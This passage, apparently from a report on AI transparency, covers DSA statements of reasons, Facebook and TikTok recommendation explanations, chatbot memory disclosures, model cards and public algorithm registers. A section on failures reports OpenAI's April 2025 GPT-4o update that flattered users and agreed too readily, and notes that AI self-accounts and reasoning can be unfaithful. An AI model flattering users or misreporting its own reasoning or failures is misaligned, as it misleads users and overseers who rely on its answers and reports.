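Google Shopping's text is the longest of the standard ones, but it explains how the system works in general, in a field meant for the facts of one decision. It has the same weakness as "We consider income, debts and payment history" in a letter to Dana. The sentence from Facebook and Instagram is shorter and repeats what the seller or poster already knows. A merchant who reads AliExpress's text, by contrast, can correct the brand name and list the product again.

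Platforms issue too many of these statements for people to write them by hand. In late July 2026, the database listed 3.24 billion from the previous six months, or about 18 million a day, according to the European Commission. AliExpress's entries suggest that software can still fill in the details, although naming a wrong brand is easier than explaining why a joke counts as harassment.

The 2023 sample is limited because it dates from two months after the database opened and more than half of it came from Google Shopping. Users may also receive fuller notices than those in the database, since they can see which post the notice refers to and platforms must remove personal data before publishing. Researchers can't check this from the database alone.

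Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million statements from eight platforms in the second half of 2025. By then, the Commission had introduced common templates for the platforms' periodic transparency reports and adjusted the database to match. All eight platforms still had problems with the format, timeliness, consistency or completeness of their data, and many faults identified in earlier studies remained. Better templates mainly help outsiders compare platforms, and a perfectly formatted statement can still fail to explain a decision to the user.

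Ranucci and colleagues partly blame the database's design. A platform must choose one of 17 categories for each decision, including "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". That category's subcategories include age-specific restrictions and goods the platform doesn't allow, which overlap with the categories for protecting minors and for prohibited products. Since almost any forbidden post also breaks the platform's terms, this category and a more specific one often both apply, and there is no rule for choosing between them. The vaguer category takes less effort to choose and commits the platform to a less specific reason.

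### Contesting a decision without knowing the reason

Vague reasons matter most to people who want to appeal. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argues in a complaint about Instagram that users often can't tell why the platform suspended their account or how a post broke its rules, and that users who ask for details get a late answer or none. These are one side's allegations, but they are consistent with the standard sentences in the database.

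In the DSA's first two years, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, as Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. People are more likely to contest decisions they believe are mistaken, so the 30% can't be taken as the error rate for all removals. The figures also leave out users who gave up because they couldn't work out what to object to.

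Users can also go to an independent dispute body, but it needs to see the content. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, reports a large number of "default decisions" in its *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026). It makes these decisions in the user's favour because the platform hasn't supplied the content. Nobody has examined whether the post broke the rules, so the user still doesn't know whether she can safely post something similar.

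The Commission has made some progress on making it easier to complain. On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's commitments legally binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has four months to simplify how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Users must be able to reach the reporting tool in no more than two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. A shorter route to the complaint form will help Britni if she already knows what to write in it.

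### Failures that affect everyone

Some failures affect too many outputs to explain one at a time. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began to withdraw it three days later and published two accounts of what had happened.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, was much more specific. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Results from its standard tests and a user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for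 flattery and released the update anyway.

If someone asked ChatGPT on 26 April whether to leave a secure job for a risky business and it encouraged her, this account gives her a reason to distrust that encouragement. Nothing in the conversation itself would have done so. She still can't tell whether the model would have answered differently without the update, because someone would have to put the same question to the earlier version to find out.

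Developers' reports also depend on their willingness to look for and publish their own mistakes, which is one reason for outside investigations. OpenAI disclosed further incidents in 2026. An agent's account of its own failure can be false, so investigators need logs and other independent records.

People affected by an error may not read a published report about it. If a faulty update led Navigator to suspend 400 safe routes, an article on the company's website could explain the fault to everyone affected. Britni would still need a message telling her that her route was among them, that it is visible again, and whether Navigator will pay her for the lost advertising revenue.

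## Disclosures of personalisation and change

Britni at least knows that Navigator has made a decision about her route. People often don't know that an app has chosen something specially for them, because a list of recommended routes looks the same whether everyone gets it or only one person does. A personalisation disclosure gives them that information. A complete one covers four points:

- that the company's software fitted the output to this person
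- which data the software used
- what it inferred from them
- how the person can change the result

Suppose Ines opens Navigator and finds a lake route at the top of her screen. The app could cover all four points in 23 words: "We picked this route for you because you saved two lake routes in May, so we think you prefer calm water. Change this."

Google PAIR describes what can happen without such a message. A navigation app alerts someone to leave in five minutes for an appointment. She agreed to share her calendar when she installed the app, but has forgotten. She may become suspicious of the app, or assume that it has her whole schedule and miss an appointment she wrote down on paper. Google PAIR recommends naming the calendar in the alert and offering to stop the sharing.

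### Labels, reasons, data lists and controls

Companies often spread the four points over several places.

| Form | Example on Navigator | What Ines learns | What she doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Picked for you" | The app fitted the route to her | The data, the inference and how to change it |
| Stated reason | "Because you saved Heron Lake" | One fact behind this route | Whether other facts mattered more |
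| Data list | "Your interests: lakes, short trips, beginner routes" | What the company has inferred about her | Which interests led to this route |
| Control panel | A switch for "Use my saved routes" | What she can turn off | What will change if she does |

The label is the least informative, since "Picked for you" would still be true if Navigator switched from using her saved routes to using her income. Only the stated reason concerns a particular output. *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* (Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues, 2025) notes that Instagram and LinkedIn have begun to show such reasons. Users can rarely check these reasons themselves, so researchers have had to check them.

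### Testing Facebook's reasons for its advertisements

Facebook gives people a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?" beside each advertisement, and a page listing the interests and other traits it has inferred about them. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested both in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). They divided ad delivery into three stages: Facebook infers people's traits, the advertiser chooses which traits to target, and an auction decides which advertisement each person sees. The page covers the first stage and the button covers the second. Even a perfect explanation from the button would therefore not show why an advertisement beat its competitors in the auction, which the study left aside.

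The researchers recruited 35 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw and the reasons Facebook gave for showing them. It collected 26,173 different advertisements. The researchers then ran 135 advertising campaigns of their own, mostly for holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, targeting traits they knew the volunteers had. At least one volunteer saw the advertisement in 96 of these campaigns. Because the researchers had chosen the targeting, they could compare it with the reason Facebook gave.

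Another 79 experiments targeted people who had two or three traits at once, and Facebook never named more than one trait in its explanations. When the traits were of the same type, such as two interests, all 52 explanations collected named the one that the most users had. For example, Facebook gave video games as the reason for an advertisement aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million). When the types differed, Facebook gave priority to demographic traits, then interests, then presence on the advertiser's customer list, and finally behaviour.

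Facebook also mentioned targeting criteria the researchers had not chosen. In 65 experiments they set no location, yet Facebook told every recipient that the advertiser might want to reach people in the recipient's location. Andreou and colleagues call this misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook introduced it with "There may be other reasons". They suspect the software automatically filled a gap in its template, not that Facebook meant to deceive anyone.

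The volunteers were mostly colleagues and relatives of the researchers, so they don't represent Facebook's users. This matters less than it would in a survey, since one counterexample is enough to show that the explanations are not always complete. The study's age is a bigger limitation, because Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since moved towards letting AI find the audience for an advertisement. The advertiser's own choices therefore explain less of why someone sees it.

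### How a true reason can mislead

Suppose a lender advertises loans on Facebook to people interested in both video games and debt relief. Dana's town has 10,000 Facebook users.

| Interests | Users | In the audience? |
|---|---|---|
| Video games and debt relief | 100 | Yes |
| Video games only | 4,900 | No |
| Debt relief only | 100 | No |
| Neither | 4,900 | No |

Dana has both interests and sees the advertisement. Under the rule that Andreou and colleagues observed, Facebook would tell her that the lender wants to reach people interested in video games. This statement is true, and the interest was a cause of her seeing the advertisement, because she would not be in the audience without it. The statement therefore passes the tests of relevance and faithfulness.

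Facebook's explanation still leaves out Dana's interest in debt relief, which is what she would most want to know about. Of the 9,900 people outside the audience, 5,000 don't share her interest in video games, while 9,800 don't share her interest in debt relief. Facebook's reason can't explain why she sees the advertisement and Emil, who also plays video games, does not. She may wrongly conclude that the lender is targeting gamers in general rather than gamers with money worries.

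Andreou and colleagues point out that an advertiser could hide a sensitive target by adding a trait that almost everybody has, such as using Facebook on a mobile device (2 billion people). The audience would barely shrink, and Facebook would name the harmless trait in its explanation.

Naming the rarest trait would be more informative, but it might show "interested in debt relief" on a screen that Dana's colleagues can see. Listing every trait would suit a regulator looking for discrimination but might overwhelm someone who is only curious. Facebook could show the rarest trait after one tap and the full list after another.

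### What the list of traits left out

Like the button, the page of inferred traits was incomplete. It listed between 4 and 893 traits per volunteer, with a median of 153. Facebook also gave a source for each interest, but 97% of these explanations were vague. Some said "you liked a page related to" the interest without naming the page, so someone who wanted to remove the interest could not tell which page to unlike.

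At the time, 45% of the ready-made traits that American advertisers could choose came from data brokers, companies that collect information such as income and purchases from many sources. None of these traits appeared on any volunteer's page. When the researchers used such a trait in a campaign, Facebook named the broker but not the trait. A person could therefore find nothing objectionable on her page and still receive advertisements because of her estimated wealth.

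The statements about interests may at least have been accurate. The researchers created a new account and liked 22 pages, from which Facebook inferred 27 interests. They found no sign that Facebook misstated where the interests came from, though this was a brief test with one account.

### TikTok's reasons and what its controls do

TikTok introduced a similar feature for recommended videos. Its announcement, quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*, said the tool was meant to help people understand why they had received a particular video. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) tested it with automated accounts whose every action they knew. TikTok always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". It also gave "You commented on similar videos"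 as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment.

This fault differs from Facebook's, where the common trait was a real cause. Comments could not have caused these recommendations if the account had made none. The generic reason may be true, but it applies equally to everyone in the country, so it hardly discloses personalisation. People who comment often would have no reason to doubt the false statement, because it would fit what they remember doing.

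Mousavi and colleagues could show that a reason was false but couldn't find the true one, because they had not set TikTok's ranking rules. Their figure may also be out of date. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated earlier experiments on what influences the feed and concluded that the findings of one-off audits often hold only briefly.

A disclosure should also explain how to change the result. According to Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, TikTok has advised people that the best way to shape their feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". They tested two more specific ways to get rid of a topic: skipping the videos and marking them "Not Interested". To compare these fairly, they recorded what one account had watched and sent TikTok the same history from new accounts, which behaved differently only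 after that point.

In a first test, the accounts had all watched cooking videos.

| What the account did next | Cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was not significantly different from that of an account with no history. Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, "Not Interested" worked significantly better than skipping. But users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find the button, and they have no reason to look in a share menu for a way to see less of something.

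The effect could also wear off when accounts went back to watching the topic, as some did after 200 videos. The topic returned significantly in 11 of 15 experiments with accounts that had only skipped, and in 5 of 15 with accounts that had used the button. A user who expects "Not Interested" to be permanent will be surprised, although someone who has changed her mind may welcome the topic's return.

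These were bots that rejected every video on one topic and did little else. Real users also like, share and follow, and some of them report that the button does nothing. Kaplan and colleagues accept that both the test result and these reports can be right, because a statistically significant drop may still be smaller than a person expected. TikTok could narrow that gap by telling people how much change to expect and what might reverse it.

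### Articles 26 and 27 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022) requires an explanation with each advertisement, but only a general description of a recommender system, the software that selects and ranks what people see.

| | Advertisements (Article 26) | Recommender systems (Article 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Where | On the advertisement or directly accessible from it | In the terms and conditions |
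| When | In real time, for each advertisement and each person | At any time |
| What | That it is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears, who paid if that is someone else, and the main parameters that determined who sees it | The main parameters, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance |
| Control | How to change the parameters, where applicable | Any options to change them, and, if there are several, a way to choose between them where the content appears |

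A platform can therefore comply with Article 27 without telling anyone "because you watched X". Ines would have to read Navigator's terms to learn that saved routes count for more than location, then work out what this means for the route on her screen. TikTok goes further than the article requires by giving reasons for individual videos, but the 34% shows that a more specific explanation can be wrong in more ways.

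Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires "meaningful information" about the main parameters used to target an advertisement. Facebook's practice in 2018 would be hard to reconcile with that requirement if the one trait it named was the least informative. The article also bans advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive categories of data, such as health or religion, even if the profiling is disclosed.

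People whom an advertiser excludes never see the advertisement, so they have no button to press. If a lender excluded Dana's age group, she would not find out from any explanation on her screen. Article 39 partly fills this gap by requiring very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to keep a public repository of advertisements. The repository must include the main parameters used to target particular groups and, where applicable, to exclude them.

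Very large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the right to opt out of personalised recommendations as applying to all services within the law's scope, but Article 38 applies only to very large platforms and search engines. Most small firms are exempt from Articles 26 and 27. If Navigator is one of them, it must still give Britni a statement of reasons for the suspension, but it doesn't have to explain its recommendations to Ines.

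### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

There is more public evidence about how regulators view personalised feeds than about whether the explanations of those feeds comply. In June 2025 the European Commission made a set of commitments by AliExpress legally binding, including some on the transparency of its advertising and recommender systems. That December the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for failings in X's advertising repository.

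The largest recent cases concern platform design. In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, according to the trade publication PPC Land. It reached similar findings on Instagram and Facebook in July. The Commission suggested that Meta make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented", and Meta may contest the findings before any final decision. These cases rest on Articles 34 and 35, which oblige very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission counts addictive design among those risks. Complying with these articles is separate from explaining a feed truthfully, so a platform could do either without the other.

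Disclosure can also fail because the person who has the information doesn't pass it on. Under Article 26, platforms must let users declare that their posts are commercial and must then label those posts. Influencers often don't make this declaration, according to the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*. Very large platforms must undergo yearly independent audits, which cover this duty along with the others.

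### Assistants that remember

A chatbot with memory personalises its answers with facts from earlier conversations. Suppose Ines once mentioned a bankruptcy to a chatbot, and months later she asks it how to invest her savings. It recommends only savings accounts. If she doesn't know that the bankruptcy influenced the answer, she may mistake cautious advice tailored to her for general advice.

In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory beyond a list of saved facts, which users could read and delete, to include their past conversations. The list therefore no longer covers everything that may shape an answer. Even a complete list would have the same weakness as Facebook's page of traits, because it wouldn't show which facts affected which answers.

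In January 2026, Google addressed that connection when it introduced Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's other Google apps. The company said Gemini would try to indicate which information it had used, and that users could ask if it didn't. "Try" is appropriate because neither of the two ways to produce such an indication is fully reliable.

The model can write the disclosure itself, but its account may be unfaithful, like the reasoning discussed earlier, which often left out hints that had changed the models' answers. Alternatively, ordinary software can reliably record which stored facts the model received. Suppose the assistant receives the facts that Ines lives in Ghent, has a daughter and is a beginner at kayaking, then suggests a calm canal nearby for a weekend trip. The record would list all three facts but wouldn't show which ones affected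 the suggestion. Developers could find that out by rerunning the request with one fact removed at a time.

| Fact removed | New suggestion |
|---|---|
| Lives in Ghent | A calm lake in another region |
| Has a daughter | The same canal |
| Is a beginner | A fast river near Ghent |

In this invented case, her home town and inexperience shaped the answer, but her daughter did not. A notice listing all three would accurately record what the model received but would be misleading as an explanation. Models can also give different answers to identical requests, so the developers would need to repeat each run several times. That is too expensive to do for every message but reasonable for testing the notices before release.

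An easier check for Ines is to ask the same question in a conversation with memory switched off. If the assistant then suggests shares and bonds as well as savings accounts, she has good reason to suspect that something in its memory narrowed the first answer, though she still won't know what it was.

### Feedback, adaptation and updates

In Kelley and colleagues' third Model-U case, the car's entertainment system recommends music, but it is unclear how the driver's feedback informs its choices. The driver realises they don't know enough about how the system works. Workshop participants discuss when to ask for feedback and how to make it meaningful when people have little attention to spare.

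After dropping the children at school, the driver might press thumbs-down on a nursery rhyme. The system might then drop that song, that singer or all children's music, for this trip or for good. If jazz plays next, the driver cannot tell what the button did, because jazz might have come up anyway. Kaplan and colleagues needed copied accounts to measure a button's effect, and the driver has no copy to compare against.

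A short confirmation would help, such as "Fewer children's songs when you drive alone. Undo." Google PAIR recommends explaining in response to a user's action, since people learn cause and effect best when they see the result immediately. It also suggests that a product with both voice and a screen can leave the explanation out of the speech and show it on the screen for later, which in a car should mean after parking.

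Recommendations can also change without any feedback from the driver. Suppose the system ranks types of music with this formula:

Score = 3 × (songs played) − 4 × (songs skipped)

The driver has played six jazz songs and skipped two, which gives jazz 10 points. Folk has 12, from four songs played and none skipped, so folk comes first. Jazz would take the lead through adaptation if the driver played one more jazz song, which would raise its score to 13. It would also take the lead through an update if the company lowered the penalty for a skip from 4 to 2, which would raise its score to 14 without the driver doing anything.

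The message "Because you listen to jazz" would be true in both cases, but it wouldn't explain why the music changed after the update. The driver might skip more jazz, without knowing that each skip now counts for half as much. A better message would be: "On 3 May we changed how we count skipped songs. You may hear more of the music you sometimes skip."

The DSA requires platforms to inform users of significant changes to their terms and conditions. Because Article 27 puts the main parameters of recommender systems in those terms, a change to the published parameters may require a notice. Vaguer descriptions need updating less often. If the terms mention only "songs you play and skip", for example, the company can halve the penalty for skipped songs without changing the terms.

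Outsiders can struggle to detect updates to an algorithm. An earlier audit of TikTok had found that following an account influenced the feed most. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated the work in early 2025, watch time had the strongest effect. But records they requested from TikTok suggested that the platform might not have counted some of their test accounts' likes and follows, so they could not be sure how much of the difference came from a new algorithm. A dated public list of changes would have made this easier to work out.

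Personalised systems adapt too often to notify people of every change. Andreou and colleagues found that Facebook added or removed an average of 10.7 traits per person per day, or nearly 4,000 a year. Facebook kept no history that users could consult, so it could add a trait, use it to target advertisements and remove it before the person looked. A history would let people investigate when something seems odd, without interrupting them at other times.

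Companies can ask users before making the changes people would notice most. In another of Google PAIR's examples, a running app asks a user whether she would like harder routes after she has met her goal of 20 minutes a day on easy ones for several months. If she agrees, she will already know why her new routes are harder.

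## Help pages, model documentation and public education

People see a personalisation notice without looking for it, but they have to seek out help pages, instructions for use, model cards and public registers. They must first realise that they have a question and suspect that someone has published an answer. Education campaigns are a partial exception because teachers or broadcasters bring them to people, but people must still connect what they learned to a decision themselves.

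| Material | Who writes it | Who it is for | What it could tell someone about Dana's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help page | The lender | Applicants | The scoring rule, if the page is precise enough |
| Instructions for use | The company that built the lender's model | Loan officers | How to read the model's output, and when to doubt it |
| Model card | The model's developer | Other developers | What the model learned from, and its known weaknesses |
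| Public register | A public authority | Citizens and watchdogs | Nothing, because the lender is a private company |
| Lesson or video | Schools, companies, public bodies | Everyone | What a score and a threshold are |

### Help pages and FAQs

A help page can be as long as its subject needs. Dana can read it at home with her file beside her, days after the refusal letter. If the lender publishes its formula and threshold with a worked example, the page can pass all four tests for her. Most lenders would rather not publish that much, and a page that lists only the inputs helps her no more than the vague letter did.

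Several items in Kelley and Woodruff's rubric suit a help page better than a notice. These include whether people monitor or override the AI's decisions, how the company makes money from the product, and how the system marks low-quality results, such as decisions based on missing or out-of-date information.

Help pages also go out of date. Suppose the lender raised its threshold from 560 to 580 and forgot to change the page. Dana would read that her score of 563 was enough and base her appeal on an argument she couldn't win. A date on the page would show her that it might be outdated, and an archive of earlier versions would let an investigator see what applicants could have known at the time.

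Finding the right help page is harder than reading it. Kelley and Woodruff have noticed that companies often connect useful resources to the product poorly or not at all. If Britni searches Navigator's help centre for "route removed" and the article uses only the word "suspension", she may find nothing. A link from the notice to the right paragraph would spare her the search, while a link to the help centre's front page would still leave her to do most of it.

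### Instructions for professional users

Under the EU AI Act, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must supply instructions for use to the organisations that deploy them. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must cover, among other things:

- the system's purpose
- its accuracy, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
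- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people
- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret its output
- the measures for human oversight
- how to collect and read its logs

The information must be correct, and also "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". For the loan officer, these requirements are close to three of the four tests. The fourth, timing, depends on her, because the instructions come with the system and she has to open them again when she gets a puzzling case. Most of the list helps her decide how far to trust the model, and only the part on interpreting output is likely to help her explain a refusal to Dana.

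These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. They were postponed partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The duties may not apply to the lender's original formula, because it only adds and subtracts. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) points out that the Commission's guidelines name linear regression as an example of a method that is not AI.

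Dana may one day be able to read the instructions for the model that replaced it. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page includes them in the information that providers must file in an EU database, except for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Most of that database will be public. But according to the European Commission's *Article 71* page, only public authorities and those acting for them have to register as deployers. A private lender doesn't, so Dana could find the instructions only if she already knew which model the lender had bought.

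### What a model card contains

A model card is a short, standardised description of a model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) proposed the format, and *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that nutrition labels on food and datasheets for electronic components inspired it. A card usually has sections on training, evaluation, intended uses, limitations, environmental impact, citation and how to start using the model. A system card covers more of the finished product, including the safeguards around the model, and large AI companies often publish one with a major release.

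The card for the lender's model might state that the model was trained on 200,000 loans made between 2018 and 2023, isn't suitable for business loans, and is less accurate for people under 25. A developer would understand all of this and could use it when choosing a model. If Dana is 24, the lower accuracy for her age group gives her a reason to ask for a human review, though it doesn't explain her score.

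Model cards are even less informative when a company builds on someone else's model. The original card can't describe the instructions, data or threshold that a lender, for example, adds later. Liang and colleagues found developers warning that their model might have inherited biases from the model it was built on, so a careful reader has to read several cards.

### How complete the cards are

Liang and colleagues examined model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 it hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111, or about 43%, had cards. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

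| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were therefore most likely to record how they had built a model and much less likely to record where it fails, which is what a loan officer or an applicant would most need to know. Completed sections could also contain little information. Among the top 100 cards, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is "not intended for production". A developer can include that statement for any model, whatever its faults. Evaluation sections tended to give one overall result for a whole test set, which can hide poor performance for a particular group.

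One remedy may be to generate parts of model cards automatically. Of the 639 environmental sections that existed, 542 appeared to come from tools that write part of the card while building the model. Software can record energy use or test scores this way, but someone still has to work out which people the model shouldn't make decisions for.

A later study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's workings. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scored 97,940 automatically generated inventories of models on the same site and found that model-card documentation was the weakest of five categories, with average coverage of 19.5%. The three studies counted different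 things in different samples, so they can't show a trend, but all three found gaps in information that people outside the development team would want.

### What the largest developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed transparency scores for the companies behind the best-known models. It rated 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

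Part of the fall in scores may be because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies. However, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all scored 2 to 37 points lower than the year before, and some companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. For instance, AI21 Labs reported in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

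Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and what effects that use has. They published many test results but often described their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from questions that were already in the training data.

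A high score on the index also does not guarantee a good explanation. The index gives water consumption the same weight as the change log, though only the change log could help someone understand why a chatbot answers differently this week. The system prompt, a company's standing instructions to its model, could likewise explain why a chatbot declines a topic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the standardised data needed to track progress in explainability itself does not exist.

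### Public registers of government algorithms

When a public authority makes the decision, people may be able to look up the algorithm in a register. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020. Peljto and colleagues cite one count of 69 active repositories worldwide by 2024 and another of 34 registers in the EU. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), only 18% of countries require disclosure of government algorithms, the lowest result for any indicator in the index.

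De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied the register of an unnamed Dutch city. They focused on the entry for Avola, which turns the law on welfare benefits into software rules. Caseworkers use its result when deciding whether someone is eligible. The entry covers the data Avola uses, the caseworker's role, the relevant articles of law and the complaints procedure. It also mentions that the city has carried out two impact assessments.

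Such an entry can explain more than its general wording suggests, because the law is public. Suppose the law excludes anyone with savings above 8,000 euros and a claimant has 9,000. She can work out why she was refused from the article and her bank statement, much as Dana could from a published formula. But this is the actual reason for the decision only if the software applies the law correctly and the caseworker followed its output, and she can't check either from the register.

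Eight people from the city's staff, municipal ombudsmen's offices and civil society organisations helped the researchers map how Avola works in practice. The researchers used the maps to identify hazards they could not have seen from the register alone, including a claimant's inability to contest a wrongful decision. A study of one tool with eight participants can't establish how common such omissions are, but this one would be serious for a claimant.

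Some systems are never registered. Peljto and colleagues report criticism that the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontentious uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. They also cite Nieuwenhuizen (2024), who found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. The Dutch national register has since grown, from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 in September, according to a government letter published in the country's official gazette, Officiële bekendmakingen (2025).

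More entries in the algorithm register don't guarantee better ones. Respondents in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' study of the register's users, *Rapportage Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister*, wanted fewer empty or badly completed fields and an easier way to browse. Getting missing documents on request can also be slow. When the campaign group Bits of Freedom (2025) requested impact assessments from the ten largest Dutch municipalities, eight missed the legal deadline for a decision.

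It is also unclear who registers should be written for. De Troya and colleagues report that Rotterdam's Court of Auditors could not work out whom the city's register was meant to inform. One proposal is to write for ombudsmen, supervisors and campaigners, who can interpret technical details on a claimant's behalf. The watchdogs Nieuwenhuizen consulted found the published information of limited use, so a register written for them would need to contain more. Peljto and colleagues suggest a plain entry for the public with a link to a model card for specialists, but neither of the two leading European standards has a field for the link.

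Registers may be most useful inside government. Nieuwenhuizen found that filling in an entry makes civil servants consider whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. A claimant could benefit from that without ever hearing of the register, but it wouldn't explain why her claim was refused.

### Lessons and campaigns

*Discover AI in Daily Life* is a free video lesson from Google for middle-school students, but it is also suitable for older learners. It uses non-technical language to explain how a machine can learn from patterns in data and why developers need to avoid unfair bias. One of its examples is a farmer who uses an app to find out what is wrong with her plants.

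Kelley and Woodruff compare this kind of AI literacy with financial literacy. People should know how a rise in interest rates affects their credit card bill, but they don't need to know everything behind the rise. Similarly, a student who learns that a model repeats patterns from old data may ask a lender ten years later which data it used. Like the video about credit scoring, the lesson is easy to understand but doesn't explain why Dana's lender refused her.

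A company that sells AI has a reason, when writing a lesson about it, to prefer examples like the farmer's app to ones like Britni's lost income, even if the lesson also covers bias. Kelley and Woodruff describe the lesson's aims and content but don't report whether it helps people understand decisions later. Researchers could test that by giving the lesson to some classes and not others, then asking all the students a year later to interpret the same refusal letter.

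### How many people look

In the 2022–2023 parliamentary session, a Dutch state secretary told the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, that more than 10,000 visitors had used the national algorithm register since it opened, or about 400 people a week. That is very few in a country of nearly 18 million. The figure doesn't distinguish claimants from journalists, researchers and civil servants, or show how long visitors stayed and whether they found what they wanted.

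The evidence on model cards is less direct. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and compared downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after adding them. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as in a comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. The researchers suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch, but the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving. Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that people had read about a model's limitations, since a long card may attract them by looking professional.

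The closest evidence on help pages may be the onboarding experiment in which people spent an average of 15 seconds on an introduction placed in front of them. People who search for a help page probably have a stronger reason to read it, but many others never search. A company could find out what happens at each step, as in this invented example.

| Step | People |
|---|---|
| The lender refuses them | 1,000 |
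| They open the help centre | 200 |
| They reach the right article | 120 |
| They can then say why the lender refused them | 40 |

If the lender counted only visits, it would report that the help centre reached 200 people, although the help centre explained the decision to only 40, or 4% of those refused. To learn how many people understood the decision, the lender would have to ask them, since a reader who leaves after ten seconds may have found the answer or given up. None of the 100 indicators used by Wan and colleagues measures how many people read what a company discloses.

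### The towns beside the highway

Better help pages would do little to help the residents in the last Model-U case, whose towns fill with diverted highway traffic. Kelley and Woodruff report that one of the favourite activities in their workshops is a community engagement scenario in which participants play the different parties.

Suppose the highway takes 20 minutes and the road through a town takes 15. A driver sees the message "Leaving the highway saves 5 minutes". The message is relevant to the driver, faithful, easy to understand and on time. It doesn't help a resident of the town, who doesn't need to know why one car came past her house.

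Her council is considering a lower speed limit, which would add 3 minutes to the drive through town and reduce the time saved by leaving the highway to 2 minutes. Whether the traffic goes away depends on how much time a detour must save before the software routes drivers off the highway.

| Smallest saving that triggers a detour | After the new speed limit |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Cars stay on the highway |
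| 1 minute | Cars keep coming through town, more slowly |

Whether the policy works therefore depends on one setting in the company's software. The council would also need to know how many cars the system diverts at each hour and whether it would send them through the next town instead. Product screens wouldn't show this, because each driver needs to know about only one route, while the council is asking about thousands of trips under a speed limit that doesn't exist yet. A public register wouldn't help either if it lists only systems the government uses.

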